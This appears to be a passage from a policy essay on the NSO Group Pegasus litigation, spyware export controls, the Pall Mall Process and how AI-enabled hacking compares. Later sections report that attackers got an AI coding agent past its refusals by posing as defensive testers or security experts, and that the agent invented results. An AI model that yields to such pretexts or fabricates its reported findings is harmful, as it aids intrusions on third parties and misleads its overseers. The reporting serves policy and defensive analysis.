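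On 17 October 2025, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). That is exactly nine times the compensatory damages, down from about 376 times in the jury's award. American courts generally consider a ratio above nine to one hard to justify under the constitution, so the small compensatory award limited the punitive damages. The compensatory award was small because WhatsApp had sought compensation for its own losses, which were modest. The remaining total of about $4.4 million is less than what one European government paid for the standard package.

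Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction, potentially a much heavier penalty. It forbids NSO from developing, using or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp without permission, and from creating WhatsApp accounts. NSO must also destroy the code and data it already has. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), she wrote that WhatsApp sells privacy, so anyone who secretly reads its users' messages damages its business. She had kept the identities and occupations of the roughly 1,400 targets from the jury, and she treated them as unknown in her ruling. The judgment therefore establishes that NSO broke the law against WhatsApp, but not that the victims were journalists or activists, for which the evidence comes from the labs.

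NSO argued that Pegasus no longer used WhatsApp's servers to get onto phones, and that its remaining conduct was therefore legal. It warned that an injunction could "force NSO out of business". According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, it later asked Hamilton to suspend the order during its appeal, citing "catastrophic" harm. It also argued that the order would prevent the US government from using its products. Hamilton refused in December 2025. The appeal, which covers liability, the injunction and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026), was pending before the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals on 20 May 2026, when the press-freedom organisation CPJ (2026) and ten other groups filed a brief supporting WhatsApp. Meanwhile, the Citizen Lab was finding new Pegasus infections in Serbia, so the injunction had not put NSO out of business.

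On 8 June 2026 WhatsApp returned to court and asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new phishing attacks on its users. The evidence came from one person, Andrew Blaich, a threat investigator at Meta. He had found malicious links and 23 new WhatsApp accounts with "technical and behavioral signatures" that Meta associated with NSO's testing, but he did not explain how he recognised them. Hamilton denied the request on 16 October because WhatsApp had not proved by "clear and convincing evidence", the standard for civil contempt, that NSO had violated the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, stresses that she did not find that NSO had obeyed it.

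WhatsApp had withheld the details because they would help spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton called this "a calculated risk". Krapiva told Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024 for much the same reason. The worry is reasonable, but so is the ruling, since a company accused of contempt must be able to challenge the evidence against it. Courts can seal evidence, which would help keep it from criminals and foreign intelligence services. Sealing would help much less with NSO, because its lawyers and experts would still have to see enough to respond.

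People whose phones were hacked have had less success in court than the platform. Journalists from El Faro, a news organisation in El Salvador, also sued NSO in California. A judge dismissed their case, an appeals court revived it, and the district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal.

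### Israel's export licences

NSO cannot sell Pegasus abroad without a licence from Israel's Defence Ministry, so Israel had a way to control the spyware long before any court did. In principle this is the strongest control, because the ministry can block a sale before anyone is hacked and without having to prove anything to a judge.

Saudi Arabia is the best-known test. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 and 2022 that NSO cut off its Saudi customer after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, then restored access in 2019 with the Israeli government's encouragement. By their account, the ministry declined to renew the Saudi licence in 2020 because of abuses, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office reversed that decision after the Saudi crown prince called him. Israel was then seeking closer relations with the Gulf states. If the account is right, the licensing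 system worked as designed in 2020 until the government overruled its own officials for diplomatic reasons.

Israel tightened its export controls in November 2021, after the Pegasus Project and the American sanctions. The Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist* reported that the Defense Ministry had cut the list of countries to which firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, removing Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico. Serbia was not among the 37. Recent Pegasus infections there could mean that the list has changed, that Israel allowed an exception, or that an operator in another country was responsible.

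### American restrictions and American owners

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, to its Entity List, which means American exports to them need a licence. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that the department applies a "presumption of denial", so applications will usually be refused. The listing makes it harder for NSO to buy American technology and deters lenders and partners, but it doesn't stop foreign governments from buying Pegasus or prohibit Americans from investing in NSO.

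In March 2023, President Biden added a restriction on buyers, an executive order that bars federal agencies from operationally using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. An agency can still buy spyware that it judges to pose neither risk. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has since confirmed that it uses spyware, according to CyberScoop.

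The trial revealed that the CIA and FBI had together paid NSO $7.6 million. The *New York Times* had earlier reported that the CIA paid for Djibouti's purchase of Pegasus and that the FBI bought the software for testing.

Francisco Partners, a private equity firm in San Francisco, controlled NSO until February 2019. Gazneli testified that NSO used the firm's capital to develop the WhatsApp attacks, and Shohat testified that the firm suggested creating an American affiliate to win sales in North America. In October 2025, while still on the Entity List, NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought a controlling stake. The following month it named David Friedman, the US ambassador to Israel during Donald Trump's first term, as executive chairman.

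NSO has lobbied for years to get off the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Sandvine, another surveillance company, in 2024 and removed it within the year, after the company worked with officials on their concerns. NSO's new owners and chairman give it better connections in Washington, though neither change shows that it vets its customers any better. Democratic Representative Summer Lee wrote a letter raising questions after the news about Friedman and ICE. The listing has probably hurt NSO more than any other state control, but an administration can remove it much more easily than a court can lift an injunction, and the same government may want the product.

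### The Pall Mall Process

Under national controls, a vendor can still move abroad, and a buyer can still go to a competitor in another country. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to try to agree on common rules. It covers commercial cyber intrusion capabilities (CCICs), its term for hacking tools and services sold on a market, including spyware. Participants do not propose to abolish the trade, because many of them are customers and some are home to vendors.

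The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) lists the opening declaration's four principles as accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Roughly, states and companies should act within the law, avoid unintended harm, check what users do with the tools, and know who is in their supply chains. The Code followed in April 2025 and turned these principles into political commitments and recommendations for governments. It is "voluntary and non-binding", and 27 countries had signed it by November 2026. The declaration and the Code address the market as a whole, without singling out NSO or Pegasus.

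The guidelines for industry came on 11 November 2026, at the third conference. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies that develop, sell or finance commercial cyber intrusion capabilities should vet customers, build in technical safeguards and monitor for abuse. They should also halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and "consider" remedies for victims. Companies that ignore the guidelines face no penalty. Representatives of 43 countries attended, but only 14 governments endorsed the text, among them Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Their endorsements do not commit any vendor to follow it.

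Access Now had wanted mandatory kill switches, more transparency and stricter checks on customers. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Krapiva described the guidelines as a product of groups with "often contradicting views" and said her organisation would keep working with the process. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre was more critical, saying the guidelines fall short of what is needed to hold the industry to account. She called for binding conditions on government purchases, notification of victims and enforceable law.

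The French foreign ministry argues that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code", because governments have given their word in front of their peers and citizens. That argument is weakened by the lack of checks. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are acting at national level but have no real mechanism for reporting what they have done. The organisers have a better argument in procurement. Vendors like NSO depend on a fairly small number of government buyers, and a government can refuse to buy from a careless vendor without a treaty. However, 14 governments are a small part of a market with perhaps 100.

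The court record is also relevant to calls for mandatory kill switches. NSO could already disconnect customers, but this did not prevent the ten severe abuses, because the company used that power after the fact and at its own discretion. A mandatory switch would help only if someone other than the vendor could require its prompt use.

Starks said AI was a key topic at the November meeting. The French ministry said that work would continue as AI, growing automation and new business models raise new questions for governments and companies. The guidelines rely on a business that knows its customers and can withdraw its support. The ministry did not say how they would apply to a capable hacking tool with no vendor.

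## Where the comparison with AI-enabled hacking holds and where it fails

Many people who expect AI-enabled hacking tools to spread as Pegasus did think spyware vendors will be among the first to benefit. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, published in May 2026, argues that the spyware market has been limited because few people can find a zero-day in a product as well defended as the iPhone. If AI does part of the searching, moderately skilled vendors can produce more exploits, new vendors can start with less money, and people with little expertise can run tools that used to need specialists.

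The article adds that sanctions will become somewhat less effective, because a vendor that spends less on development has less to recover and is harder to push into losses. This is plausible for a company like NSO, which spends heavily on development. Sanctions also scare off lenders and partners, and cheaper exploits wouldn't change that, though a vendor with lower costs needs lenders less.

The article mentions only briefly that governments might use AI to build their own tools and stop buying them. That possibility may matter more for control, because Israel's export licences, the American Entity List and WhatsApp's lawsuit all target a company that sells spyware. None of them would apply to a ministry that writes its own.

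NSO sells exploits as part of a package that also includes servers, training and support. The Atlantic Council's *Countering cyber proliferation* (2021) calls this kind of business "access-as-a-service". Cheaper exploits would help a newcomer with the hardest part of the package, but the newcomer would still need the rest.

The Atlantic Council's article names no spyware vendor that uses AI to find exploits, and there seems to be no publicly documented case. This is weak evidence that vendors aren't doing it, because they have no reason to advertise their methods and a finished exploit doesn't necessarily reveal how its author found the flaw.

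### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state told Claude's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also exaggerated and invented results, so people had to check its work. Most of the hacking tools were open source, but the extent to which the operation ran without people was new.

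In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes hackers developed with AI. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. Google says the flaw was in an open-source system administration tool made by someone else, that an attacker needed a valid username and password first, and that it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit. The Atlantic Council gives a more alarming account, in which hackers exploited a flaw that would have bypassed two-factor authentication across Google's products.

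The type of flaw also limits what we can infer about phones from this case. The flaw came from the developer's mistaken assumption, written into the code, about what the program could trust. AI models are good at finding such errors because they can work out what the code was meant to do, while older scanning tools mostly look for crashes. But attacks on iPhones often begin with memory corruption, in which the attacker makes a program read or write memory it shouldn't access. The case is good evidence that AI can help criminals find a real zero-day, but it doesn't show that AI can find the kind that NSO sells.

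Six months later, attackers had automated more of the process. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes an exposed server whose AI system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a fix, located the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it with no human involved. The method works against people who haven't updated, and it means every fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs.

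Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase is large, but it covers only one month, and the figure doesn't show how many of the exploits involved AI. Defenders also face many AI-written exploits that don't work.

Google's analysts say that attackers' AI frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and control would predict this. Being noticed matters little to a criminal who wants to try thousands of websites before their owners update them, but a Pegasus customer needs the victim not to notice for months.

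AI has reduced the skill needed to hack easier targets. In November 2026, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience took six hours with two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites (Otto, 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). He reported the flaw, but a criminal could have used the same models to find it.

### What capability tests measure

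Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's NCSC tested the best public AI models on a simulated attack on a company network. Over eighteen months, the models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A full attempt cost about £65. That price is not comparable to the $7 million that European governments paid NSO, because a simulated company network is a much easier target than an updated iPhone.

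A joint British and American assessment from 23 July 2026 examined work closer to that of a spyware vendor. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its maker's control. In one test, models had to build exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages.

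Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 out of 41. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten and the strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got the same results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

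In July, the open-weight model was furthest behind at the skill that spyware vendors sell. Woodward and Rogoyski say the overall gap is real but narrowing, and the figures are several months old. The browser test also gave models known flaws to exploit, so it did not measure whether they could find new ones.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had autonomously found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and it restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability. A spyware vendor would still have to turn such flaws into working exploits, but AI would save it much of the work of finding them.

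### Two iPhone kits that leaked

The Atlantic Council's article cites two iPhone exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword, as evidence that automated expertise is already giving more people access to advanced tools. The kits do show that such tools are spreading, but AI seems to have played a small part.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the first kit, which has 23 exploits in five complete chains. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance vendor was using parts of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency from visitors with outdated iPhones. The security company iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS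 Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026).

Google found detailed comments in native English in Coruna's exploits. It found possible AI-written text only in the code that the criminals installed afterwards, where some Chinese log messages contain emojis. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes an iVerify co-founder as saying that the kit took millions of dollars to develop and resembles tools that others have attributed to the US government. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*.

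Nobody has publicly established how the kit changed hands. An insider could have sold it, just as a former general manager of an American defence contractor sold eight other exploit components to a Russian broker (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). A government that bought the kit legally could also have passed it on, as could one of the intermediaries that Graham and colleagues call essential to the trade.

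DarkSword has a similar history. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found that several commercial surveillance vendors and suspected state groups had used it since at least November 2025. Its users included customers of the Turkish vendor PARS Defense and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Atlantic Council's claim that both kits emerged outside the traditional vendor ecosystem.

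AI may have helped the Russian-linked group adapt the kit it had acquired. *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026), from the mobile security company Lookout, found signs of AI in the code that collects data from the phone and in the server page that receives it, but reported none in the exploits. Lookout thinks the group probably had little experience with phone exploits and may have used AI to extend a purchased kit, though a previous owner could also have added that code. One of its researchers told CyberScoop (2026) that such help lowers the barrier to using advanced phone exploits. That supports the argument about less skilled operators, but neither kit is evidence that AI made the exploits themselves cheaper.

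### Comparing the suppliers

How closely AI resembles Pegasus depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts a model keeps control of the parameters, which stay on its own computers while customers send requests. The maker of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the parameters.

| Feature | Pegasus | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Working exploits and people who can find them | Access to the strongest models | Hardware and skill to use the model well |
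| Cost of one more user | A licence that can cost millions | A subscription or usage fee | Computing time |
| Customer vetting | NSO's checks and an Israeli export licence | Account checks, with selective access to some models | None |
| Supplier's view of misuse | Disputed, though NSO runs much of the system | The maker can inspect requests | None once users run it themselves |
| Supplier's power to stop misuse | NSO can disconnect a customer | The maker can close accounts and block requests | None after download |
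| Copying | Exploits can leak or be captured | Someone would have to steal the parameters | Anyone can copy it |
| Forensic traces | Process names and servers that many attacks share | Traces on the victim's device and the maker's logs | Traces on the victim's device only |
| Benefit to defenders | Captured exploits lead to fixes | Finds flaws for makers to fix | The same, with a somewhat weaker model |

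A hosted model is in some ways easier to police than Pegasus. How much NSO can see is disputed, and Poland's prime minister says it had full access to the data collected in Poland, according to The Hacker News' *Poland’s PM Says NSO Group Had Full Access to Data* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic could see what the espionage group asked Claude to do, and it disclosed the campaign within about two months. Google has also disabled accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sent descriptions of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model and followed its instructions. But the attackers had prepared for this by making the malware's access keys replaceable.

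Vetting is harder for a service with a huge number of customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who pose as security experts to get past a model's refusals, and others who use middlemen and automated sign-ups to obtain anonymous accounts. A real security researcher may ask for the same help as a criminal.

Anthropic avoided much of this problem with Mythos by giving it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. As with NSO's claimed vetting, a private company decided who could be trusted with a dangerous tool. But Anthropic chose organisations that had software to repair, while NSO's customers want to break into other people's phones. NSO can also profit from a customer that abuses its product, whereas careless vetting by Anthropic would have undermined the programme's purpose.

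On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class as the restricted one for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes its safeguards, which sent some requests to a weaker model. The restricted release therefore gave defenders a head start of about two months, after which safety depended on filters and monitoring.

Restricting AI also disrupts more lawful activity than restricting Pegasus, because most people who use a general-purpose model have lawful reasons. In June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Putting NSO on the Entity List caused no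 comparable disruption, because Pegasus has no use except intrusion.

Open-weight models fit the precedent worst. Coruna stopped working on updated phones once Apple had fixed the flaws it exploited, but the owner of a downloaded model can use it again on the next version of the software. If open-weight models become good enough to build phone exploits, no supplier will be able to cut off their users as NSO could cut off its customers.

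Investigators would also lose some of their best evidence. The labs that investigate Pegasus rely on traces that many of its attacks share, and an attacker who uses AI to write separate tools for each victim might leave much less in common between cases. If the attacker uses a hosted model, the maker's logs could make up for this and may even show who the intended victims were, but nobody keeps such logs when an attacker runs the model on their own computer.

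### Whether defenders gain more

The best reply to this argument is that defenders can use AI to find flaws too. When Apple fixes a flaw, it protects every iPhone that installs the update, while a spyware vendor has to keep finding flaws that Apple has missed. If AI makes flaws easier to find, there could be fewer left for anyone to sell. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google already uses AI agents to find and fix flaws. The Atlantic Council recommends programming languages that prevent most memory errors, which would remove many of the flaws that phone spyware relies on, but not logic errors like the one in Google's May case.

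This reply is stronger for a company like Apple than for the people who use its phones, because a fix only protects people once they install it. Apple fixed one of Coruna's flaws in January 2024, and criminals were still exploiting it at the end of 2025. AI also shortens the time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw it repairs, as the automated system on the exposed server showed. Defenders could therefore find more flaws than attackers do and still leave many people exposed, especially those with older phones. Some protection doesn't depend on knowing the flaw. For example, Coruna stopped its attack when it detected that a phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's restrictive setting for people at high risk.

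Better defence also does not reduce governments' demand for access to phones. If AI makes exploits harder to find, the remaining ones will probably cost more, and at least some states will pay. States can also run AI models themselves, and then no outside company could see or stop misuse. *‘You want to control your own AI’* (Collins, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of NSO's founders urged governments to control their own AI instead of relying on American companies.
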